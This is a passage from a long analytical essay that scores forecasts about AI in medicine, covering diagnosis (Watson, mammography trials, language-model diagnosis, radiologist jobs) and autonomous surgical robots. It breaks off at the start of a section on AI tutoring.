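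That August, Khosla told a health technology conference in San Francisco that machines would replace 80% of doctors. Liu (2012), a primary care doctor in the audience, described the talk in *Vinod Khosla*. The closest thing to a date for the 80% is the title of Khosla's slides, *2030*, which he labelled an exercise in speculation and musings.

By 2016 people were also repeating the claim that AI already diagnosed cancer better than the best doctors. Because this claim was about the present, it can't be defended by saying it needs more time to come true.

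### Watson for Oncology

Much of the publicity behind the cancer claim concerned Watson, the IBM computer system that had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions on television in 2011. In 2013 IBM, the insurer WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a New York hospital, launched a version that advised doctors on cancer. Samuel Nussbaum, chief medical officer of WellPoint, the product's only reseller, said that doctors made accurate treatment decisions in lung cancer only half the time and that Watson could make them 90% of the time, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson’s open for healthcare business, claiming 90% accuracy*. His figures were for choosing treatments for patients who already had a diagnosis. Memorial Sloan Kettering's launch announcement, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, stated that oncologists at the first two clinics "will begin testing the product".

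Doctors at the University of Tokyo had spent months treating a 60-year-old woman for acute myeloid leukaemia without success. In August 2016 they gave her data to Watson, which took ten minutes to correctly identify a rarer form of leukaemia. *Watson Proving Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Cancer* (Feldman, 2016) reported the case, but one success cannot support the headline's claim about doctors in general. We would also need to know how many other patients Watson had assessed and how often it was wrong.

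The Watson product that IBM sold to hospitals could not have beaten the best doctors, because it copied their recommendations. A 2017 investigation by STAT, a medical news site, found that a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what Watson should recommend for each kind of patient. Watson then searched the medical literature for supporting papers. The doctors did not train it on whether patients had lived or died. Such a system could usefully spread one hospital's judgement to places with fewer specialists, but it had no way to learn that the judgement was mistaken.

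IBM had run no clinical trial of the product. Most of the published research measured how often Watson agreed with local oncologists. Agreement ranged from 96% for some cancers in some countries to about 33% at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it. These rates don't show whether Watson's advice or the doctors' is better for patients, since Watson can agree with doctors by reproducing current practice, and the low Danish rate may only mean that Danish doctors treat cancer differently from New York ones.

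In July 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson, according to Morris (2018), *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*. IBM and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained Watson on hypothetical patients. The hospital replied that the bad advice had come up in system testing and never reached a real patient, according to Advisory Board (2018), a health care research company. By then the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had shelved a separate Watson project after spending more than three years and $60 million on it. IBM sold most of its Watson health business to an investment firm in 2022.

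### From stored images to patients

IBM skipped tests that would have settled the question early. Researchers can test diagnostic software in four ways, each harder and more informative than the one before:

- *Accuracy on stored images.* They run the software on old scans for which they know the right answer, often against doctors who read the same scans.
- *Performance in a new hospital.* They repeat the exercise with patients and scanners that the developers never used.
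- *A randomised trial.* They assign patients by chance to care with or without the software, while doctors do their normal work.
- *Patient outcomes.* They follow the patients to see whether fewer of them fall seriously ill or die.

Developers have plenty of evidence from stored images. One commercial program for reading mammograms did better than 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of images, according to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging.

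Diagnostic models often perform worse in a new hospital. Deena Mousa, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (September 2025) and found that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, partly because they use different equipment and record data differently. Among the models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

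An earlier generation of mammogram software performed better in the laboratory than in clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 after trials in which doctors with the software outperformed doctors without it. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms that 43 clinics took between 1998 and 2002. The seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

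Doctors' behaviour, which tests of the software alone cannot measure, may explain part of the failure. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, 20 specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without prompts caught 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, perhaps because doctors took the absence of a prompt to mean that the film was clear.

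### The MASAI trial

Modern mammogram software has done much better. The strongest evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes.

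The main question was about *interval cancers*, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew in the meantime. The rate is a better guide to patients' welfare than the number of cancers found at screening, because it counts what screening failed to catch. The final results appeared in January 2026:

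| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review that covers the trial. The researchers set out to show that AI did no harm, which they defined as ruling out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI met that standard. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, did not find that AI reduced interval cancers,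 because a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21. If the extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Most of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, when treatment is harder, or might never have caused trouble. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Deciding between the two would take years of follow-up, and the trial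 did not measure deaths.

MASAI kept a radiologist on every mammogram, so it tested AI as an assistant. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing Hinton's forecast. Two radiologists and an AI program assessed the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as the two radiologists together, with an uncertainty range of 93% to 104%. The AI replaced the radiologists only for the first reading, and humans still discussed the flagged mammograms before recalling anyone.

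Evidence from ordinary practice agrees with the trials. In Germany's national screening programme, radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women between 2021 and 2023 and could choose whether to use an AI viewer for each examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reported 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with no rise in the number of women called back for more tests. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because radiologists chose when to use the viewer and may have used it on different kinds of cases. The study corrected for this statistically, and the gain of about 18% is plausible next to MASAI's 29%.

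### Language models and general diagnosis

Khosla had in mind a machine that could diagnose any complaint described to it, not just read mammograms. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the first systems that could plausibly do this. In December 2024, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and other institutions posted *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The journal *Science* published the work in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman".

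Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same written records of 76 real patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department to two experienced physicians and to o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing their source. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two physicians. By hospital admission the scores were 82%, 79% and 70%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

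Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But doctors and nurses had written those data, and o1 never saw or questioned a patient. Peter Brodeur, another of the researchers, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary and harmful tests. However, o1 is now two years old and current models are much stronger, so the study probably understates what AI can do with a written record today.

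*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system, which questioned 100 adults by text about their symptoms before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician monitored the conversations for safety and never had to step in. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Graders who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. However, the clinicians were given AMIE's list before they saw the patient, which may have improved their diagnoses and may also have shifted the final diagnosis in the chart toward AMIE's suggestions. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant women and mental health complaints.

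The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool based on a language model that checks clinicians' decisions and shows a green, yellow or red light. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. In a later randomised trial, 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without a full medical degree, saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) concluded that the tool was safe and that any benefit was "probably modest".

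The tool may still have an effect despite that result. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician decides, so better decisions can change only a few outcomes. Detecting a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the medical reference service Epocrates.

A language model's wrong advice can also mislead doctors, as wrong prompts once misled mammogram readers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with a model's advice, without being told that some of the advice was wrong. The physicians did better overall with the model, but its errors misled them. The value of such a tool therefore depends on how often it is wrong in real use and whether its users can tell.

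### Ten years of radiologist numbers

If AI reduced hospitals' need for doctors, radiologists should be among the first affected, because they work with digital images and companies have built more AI for them than for any other specialty. Mousa counted over 700 radiology models that the FDA had cleared for sale by September 2025, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has nevertheless grown by about 10% in ten years, according to University of Virginia economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The American population grew by about 6% over the same period, so the number per person has risen only slightly. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been advertised for more than 60 days.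 Hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025.

Radiologists' pay has risen as well. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for the same year from a different survey. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over that decade, so the real gain is nearer 9%. Real pay falls for workers whose skill a machine has devalued, but radiologists' pay still rose.

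About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* lists the main uses as deciding which scans to read first, sharpening images and summarising reports. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, a radiologist who helped build an AI tool for kidney images saves 15 to 30 minutes on each examination with it, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*. But in a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of those who had begun using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

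### Why better software has not meant fewer radiologists

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, planning scans and teaching. Most AI models also look for a single finding in one type of image, so even the reading can be only partly automated.

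Demand for scans can also grow. Suppose the other 64% of the work rises in step with the number of scans, and AI halves reading time. Each scan then takes 0.18 + 0.64 = 0.82 times as much work as before, so the same staff can handle about 22% more scans (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22). American radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up the whole saving. If software did all the reading, scans would have to grow by 56% to keep everyone employed. These estimates rely on an old study of hospital staff. Many radiologists now work from home and do little except read, so AI could free more of their time than the estimates suggest.

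Growth of 56% is plausible. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. According to Mousa, nobody lost a job as a result, and across the United States the use of imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors ordered more scans when results came back faster. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to produce can increase the total spent on producing it.

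AI has probably not caused much of the recent growth. Half of radiologists don't use it, and the American population is ageing and better insured than in 2010. The switch to digital imaging shows that making scans cheaper to read can raise demand, but it is too early to conclude that AI has done so.

Law and insurance are the remaining reason. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. One insurer, Berkley, sells a policy clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". These rules make it hard to know how many radiologists the software could replace. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could already replace "a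 great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* argues that AI is not ready to do so at any meaningful scale. ScreenTrustCAD supports Katz's claim for breast screening, but no trial of similar quality covers the full range of scans.

### The task and the advice

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, remembers that nobody on stage challenged Hinton. According to Gans, Hinton conflated his prediction that AI would take over diagnosing from images with his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction lay within Hinton's expertise, but he had no special knowledge of other things the advice depended on, such as what radiologists do all day, how many scans doctors would order, and what regulators would allow.

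Following the advice would have done harm even if the prediction had been right. American radiologists spend five years or more in specialist training, so stopping in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new ones from about 2021. The country would now have at least 5,000 fewer radiologists, while employers are already advertising thousands of posts. Somebody who gave Hinton's prediction an 80% chance could sensibly have kept training radiologists, because a surplus does much less harm than a shortage.

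Hinton has since revised his view twice. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In June 2026 he called his forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He explained that cheaper reading leads to more scans, and that he had misunderstood the job because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

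He also misremembers the forecast. He told Big Technology that he had predicted radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years, and that he had said it in a hospital lecture and not as a public statement. On the conference stage, he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, perhaps in ten years. That claim about capability held up rather better than the deployment claim he remembers, which failed completely.

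### Systems that act without a doctor

A few systems make medical decisions alone. The oldest is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs the back of the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The FDA allows this only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the software has to reject blurred or poorly lit pictures. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for errors if the clinic has followed the rules, so clinics can use it even though insurers are reluctant to cover such errors.

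In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor's visit. The pilot excludes pain medicines and ADHD drugs. Physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone. The AI continues treatments that a doctor has already chosen, so it does not diagnose.

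These systems handle narrow problems where a mistake is usually recoverable, and in Utah a doctor's supervision is reduced only as the evidence grows. Khosla's 80% forecast would require the same permission for most of medicine. Robots that operate on patients face separate tests.

### Patients' bills

Diamandis expected a diagnosis to cost about as much as the electricity used to produce it. There is no good evidence that patients pay less for diagnosis because of AI, and in several cases the software increased the cost. Until 2018, Medicare paid radiologists about $7 extra for each mammogram they read with the 1990s software. IBM charged hospitals between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson.

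The MASAI result shows why a saving in radiologists' time may never reach patients as lower prices. Cutting radiologists' reading by 44% is a large gain for a health service that is short of them, but Swedish women already get free screening. In the United States, a physician must still sign the report and still collects the fee. The closest thing to a financial saving in the trials came from Kenya, where clinicians with the AI tool chose cheaper antibiotics, according to ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice*. Medical prices overall have risen since 2016, though many things besides diagnosis affect them.

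Anyone with a phone can now describe symptoms to a free chatbot and get a plausible list of causes at no extra charge, just as they can take a photograph. But a pharmacist or an insurer will rarely act on a chatbot's opinion, so a person who turns out to be ill still pays for a doctor.

### Verdicts

| Forecast | Due | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer claim: AI already diagnoses better than the best doctors | 2016 | Missed | Rested on one patient and a remark about treatment |
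| Hinton: deep learning reads scans better than radiologists | 2026 | Partly met | Equals two radiologists at finding breast cancer, unproven for most scans |
| Hinton: enough radiologists without training more | 2026 | Missed | 7,469 jobs advertised in May |
| Khosla: a machine's opinion far more accurate than the average doctor's | January 2027 | Partly met | Ahead on written emergency records, about level when it questions patients |
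| Khosla: machines replace 80% of doctors | About 2030 | Not yet due | A few narrow systems act alone |
| Diamandis: software diagnoses as well as good doctors | July 2036 | Partly met | True in breast screening and on written cases |
| Diamandis: clinics rely on it routinely | July 2036 | Partly met | About half of US radiologists use some AI |
| Diamandis: a diagnosis costs about as much as the electricity | July 2036 | Not yet due | Free chatbot opinions, no sign of lower bills |

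Hinton's capability claim is the hardest to score. By the five-year deadline it would be a clear miss, because in 2021 the evidence came mostly from stored images. By the ten-year deadline it depends on whether "better than radiologists" means better at some diseases or at everything radiologists read, which Hinton never specified. Taking "completely obvious" to mean the 93% that Kent assigned to "almost certain", the forecast adds 0.86 to the sum of squared errors if judged false and 0.005 if judged true.

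## Robotic surgery, scored by laboratory tests and hospital records

Surgeons use robots in millions of operations a year, but they control nearly all of these robots by hand. The forecasts of robot surgeons were about machines that perform surgery by themselves, and most of the evidence on those comes from animals and from tissue outside the body.

### The forecasts

Diamandis wrote in 2016 that the best surgeons would be robots "in the near future". He expected each one to draw on data from millions of earlier operations, at a cost approaching zero. His essay's overall forecast covers a decade or two, so it runs until July 2036 at the latest.

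Verb Surgical had a more modest plan, in which a surgeon would stay in control. Johnson & Johnson and Verily, Alphabet's life sciences company, founded the company in 2015 to build a smaller, cheaper robot and to connect the robots so that software could learn from every operation. They hoped to have a product on sale by about 2020.

Musk has made the boldest recent forecasts. In April 2025 he wrote that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and "the best human surgeons within ~5 years", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts robots will outshine even the best surgeons*. In January 2026, on the podcast that Diamandis hosts, he shortened this to three years "at scale" and said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would probably provide more great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. The world has over a million surgeons, so Tesla would need more than a million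 skilled robots by January 2029. The Independent noted that Musk had first suggested production models for 2023 and later moved the sales date to 2026. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told the paper that widespread robotic surgery of this kind would be impossible for "many, many years".

Musk supported the forecast with the example of LASIK, in which a computer-controlled laser reshapes the eye. He said he wouldn't want even the steadiest ophthalmologist to do it with a hand-held laser, according to Fortune (2026). The example is fair because a machine outperforms human hands at that task. How well it applies to other operations depends on what the machine has to decide for itself.

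### Levels of surgical autonomy

Engineers grade surgical robots on a scale similar to the one for cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched the FDA's records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023:

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
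| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Also draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans, operates and changes the plan as it goes, with a surgeon overseeing it | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | 0 |

These are shares of robot models. The share of operations at Level 1 is probably even higher, because the most widely used robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is at that level. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient.

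Some robots carry out steps on living patients by themselves. TSolution One plans a hip or knee replacement and mills the bone while the surgeon watches. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon has mapped the area. Some dental robots can drill the hole for an implant and place it, as *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes. Researchers disagree about how to grade such machines. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, puts laser eye surgery and bone milling at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at Level 3.

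In all these cases a human approves the plan before the machine starts, and the target barely changes shape or can be held still. A hair-transplant robot, also at Level 3, adjusts when the patient moves, but a mistake destroys only a hair follicle. Removing a gallbladder is harder because the organ stretches and slips as soon as an instrument touches it. As of September 2026, no robot had removed one from a patient by itself. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, described such work as still preclinical, meaning not yet tried on people.

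### Stitching pig bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) gave forecasters their best evidence in 2016. Azad Shademan and colleagues had it sew together two ends of pig intestine, on tissue outside the body and in living pigs. STAR beat human surgeons on several measures, including how evenly it spaced its stitches, which matters because a leak from such a join can kill a patient. But the researchers operated through an open cut and marked the bowel with fluorescent dots so the cameras could follow it.

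By 2022 STAR could do keyhole surgery, through small openings with a camera, which is harder because the instruments have little room. Software used the camera images to work out where the join should start and end, and the robot moved a motorised stitching tool into place. A human still approved the plan. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in four pigs, STAR placed its needle and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did.

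The robot was consistent partly because it kept correcting itself. According to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, it placed 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt in later tests on live animals, so about a third needed another try. Retrying may do no harm in bowel, but it is riskier next to a large blood vessel.

### Gallbladders outside the body

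Engineers wrote STAR's planning rules by hand. A Johns Hopkins University team that included Axel Krieger, who had also worked on STAR, instead trained a robot to imitate people. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, and it succeeded on all eight without human help.

One part of the system watches the camera images and gives instructions in plain language, such as to move the left gripper closer, and the other part turns them into movements. The researchers collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by missing a grip, and then showed it how to recover. The system used this training in the tests. Once, when the clip applier moved toward both of the tubes connected to the gallbladder, the language part redirected it to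 one.

The robot did only the clipping and cutting stage of the operation, a sequence of 17 tasks. It took longer than a human surgeon, though Electronics360 reported that the results were comparable. The gallbladders had no blood supply, so the researchers used red dye to test whether the robot could work when the tissue looked bloody.

Eight successes in eight operations is a small sample. If the system really failed on 31% of gallbladders, it would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. Showing with the same confidence that a robot's rate was lower would take about 1,000 operations without one of these injuries.

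Small errors also compound over a long sequence. A robot that got each of 17 tasks right 99% of the time, and could not correct a failure, would finish the sequence only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84). This is why recovering from mistakes matters so much to the Johns Hopkins result.

### Living animals

Researchers moved from organs outside the body to living animals within months. In 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that its system had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. On December 24 of that year, the Toumai robot, made by the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot, removed the gallbladder of a live 30-kilogram pig. According to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*, the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected itself to finish the rest. The company had trained its software on 23,000 recorded operations. The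 pig's blood was circulating and its organs were moving, so this test addresses some of the objections to the Johns Hopkins one, though it involved only one animal.

The clearest case of a robot outperforming people came from eye surgery, in injections that, like LASIK, depend above all on precision. In January 2026 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that its ARISE system had succeeded in every injection it made beneath the retina and into the retina's veins, in pig eyes and in living animals. Its positioning errors were about 80% smaller than in injections by hand and 55% smaller than in injections by a robot under human control.

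Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix. They fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits and tested the robot on four others. It completed the operation in three, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time and cutting with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on one arm stopped the robot before it touched any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

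The surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot which stage of the operation it had reached. The researchers' software for recognising the stage from video agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time. The robot could therefore make the movements but could not reliably identify the stage of the operation, which surgeons most need to know when something goes wrong.

Results on simpler tasks are still uneven. *ProCut* (October 2026) reported ten attempts to cut chicken skin along a line that a person had drawn on the camera image. Five succeeded, and two failed because the software misread the image.

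Humanoid robots, the kind Musk has in mind, are further behind. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (July 2026) covered two operations at the University of California San Diego. In one, a humanoid robot removed a gallbladder with a human surgeon assisting, and in the other, two humanoids worked side by side. Both operations succeeded, but surgeons controlled the robots remotely, which is Level 1.

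### Surgeon-controlled robots in hospitals

Surgeons did about 3.15 million operations with da Vinci robots in 2025, up from roughly 750,000 in 2016. In the most recent detailed US data, surgeons used a robot for 24% of keyhole abdominal operations. Yee and colleagues cite this figure from a national sample, which covers hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019.

Randomised trials show modest benefits, mostly in difficult operations. ROLARR, which David Jayne and colleagues published in 2017, assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to keyhole surgery with or without the robot. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The robotic operations cost about £980 more each. REAL, a larger Chinese trial, had more favourable results. After three years, cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of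 patients who had robotic surgery and 4.0% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery. The rectum lies deep in a narrow space, where instruments that bend like a wrist are most useful. Leang, Lourensz and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load*, found that the robot also made joining the bowel more precise and less mentally demanding.

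These trials compare two tools in the hands of trained surgeons, so even a clear win for the robot would not show that it could operate alone. They do show that a better tool can cost more. Medical Brief put the surgical robot market at nearly $10 billion a year and the number of robotic operations in 2024 at about 2.7 million:

$10 billion / 2.7 million ≈ $3,700 an operation

This figure is probably too high for a typical operation, because the total includes new machines that hospitals will use for years. But the robot would have to become far cheaper before the cost of surgery could approach zero.

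Replacing the surgeon would save less than Diamandis assumed. For a keyhole gallbladder removal, Medicare pays the surgeon roughly $650 and the hospital more than $5,000. Most of the bill is for the operating room, nurses, equipment and recovery. An autonomous robot could make surgery more widely available where surgeons are scarce, and it might shorten hospital stays by making fewer mistakes. If it replaced only the surgeon and did that work for free, the price would fall by about a tenth, and the cost of the robot could easily exceed that saving.

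### What became of Verb Surgical

Verb never sold a robot. Johnson & Johnson bought out Verily's share in early 2020 and absorbed the project into its own robot, Ottava, whose arms are built into the operating table. The company then delayed Ottava by about two years. Surgeons first used it on patients in a 2025 trial, and Johnson & Johnson applied to the FDA in January 2026 for permission to sell it. A surgeon controls Ottava from a console, as with da Vinci.

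Verb had money, engineers from Google's parent company and a partner that already sold surgical instruments to hospitals, yet it had not released its Level 1 machine by 2020. That is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates for Level 4 and Level 5 machines, which have to meet the same requirements and also make their own decisions.

### From the laboratory to a patient

The animals in these experiments were mostly healthy, whereas surgeons often remove a gallbladder because it is inflamed, and scar tissue can hide the ducts they must tell apart. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article on autonomous surgery, compares anatomy to the road a self-driving car uses and the instruments to the car itself. In surgery, breathing and gut movements shift the anatomy during the operation, and different organs can look alike. Patients also vary, and a surgeon finds some of the anatomy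 only after opening the patient, whereas Waymo could map a city before sending its cars there.

A self-driving car can usually stop when it can't handle a situation, but a surgical robot that stops while an artery is bleeding makes things worse unless a person can take over at once. At least at first, someone trained to do the whole operation would therefore have to stand by, and the hospital would still be paying that person. Surgeons who mostly supervise would also get less practice for the emergencies in which patients need them.

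The law adds to the delay. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 robots reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a route that usually requires no new trials on patients. A robot that makes its own decisions has no obvious equivalent, and the FDA may demand its strictest review. The surgeon currently approves whatever the robot does and carries most of the responsibility. If the robot chose the next cut, a court would have to divide the blame for an injury among the surgeon, the hospital and the developer. Nordqvist cites a 2026 white paper on surgical AI that calls for clearer standards on this.

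### Verdicts

| Forecast | Due | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis: a robot operates better than the best surgeons | July 2036 | Not yet due | Ahead of experts at a few precise steps, in animals |
| Diamandis: hospitals let robots perform ordinary operations | July 2036 | Not yet due | Surgeons control 86% of cleared models throughout |
| Diamandis: the cost of surgery approaches zero | July 2036 | Not yet due | Robots have added to the cost |
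| Verb Surgical: a cheaper robot on sale | About 2020 | Missed | Never sold one |

Lasers and bone-milling robots already do parts of some operations better than a human hand could, which arguably meets part of the first claim. But surgeons were using both before 2016, so they can't count as a forecast coming true. Musk's forecasts are too recent for the tally and not yet due. His three-year version looks much less likely than the other, because no humanoid robot has yet done an operation on its own, even in a pig.

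Diamandis's forecast has more time left, but the schedule is tight. Quast reports that some researchers think trials of fully autonomous surgery on people could begin within a decade. If they began in 2035, researchers would have about a year to show that a robot was better than the best surgeons, and counting rare injuries takes thousands of patients. The recent animal results make an earlier start plausible. If a robot first operated on patients in 2029, researchers would have seven years, which might be enough for one common operation such as gallbladder removal but probably not for surgery in general.

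## AI tutoring, scored by randomised trials in schools

Schools can test AI tutors quickly and with none of the danger that slows research on surgical robots, so researchers have run many randomised trials of them since 2023. The trials show that pupils can learn a good deal from a carefully designed tutor when they use it, but that most pupils who get one in an ordinary school hardly use it.

### The forecasts

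Diamandis expected AI professors to fit their teaching to each student's abilities and go at exactly the right pace. "The child of a billionaire or the child of a pauper" would get the same education.

Jose Ferreira founded Knewton, an American firm whose software chose lessons and exercises to suit each student. In 2015 he called the software a "robot tutor in the sky that can semi-read your mind", according to GBH (2015), a public broadcaster in Boston. It could supposedly work out a student's strengths and weaknesses "down to the percentile". Knewton had spent seven years and more than $100 million on the software when it offered a free version to the public, the Daily Herald reported.

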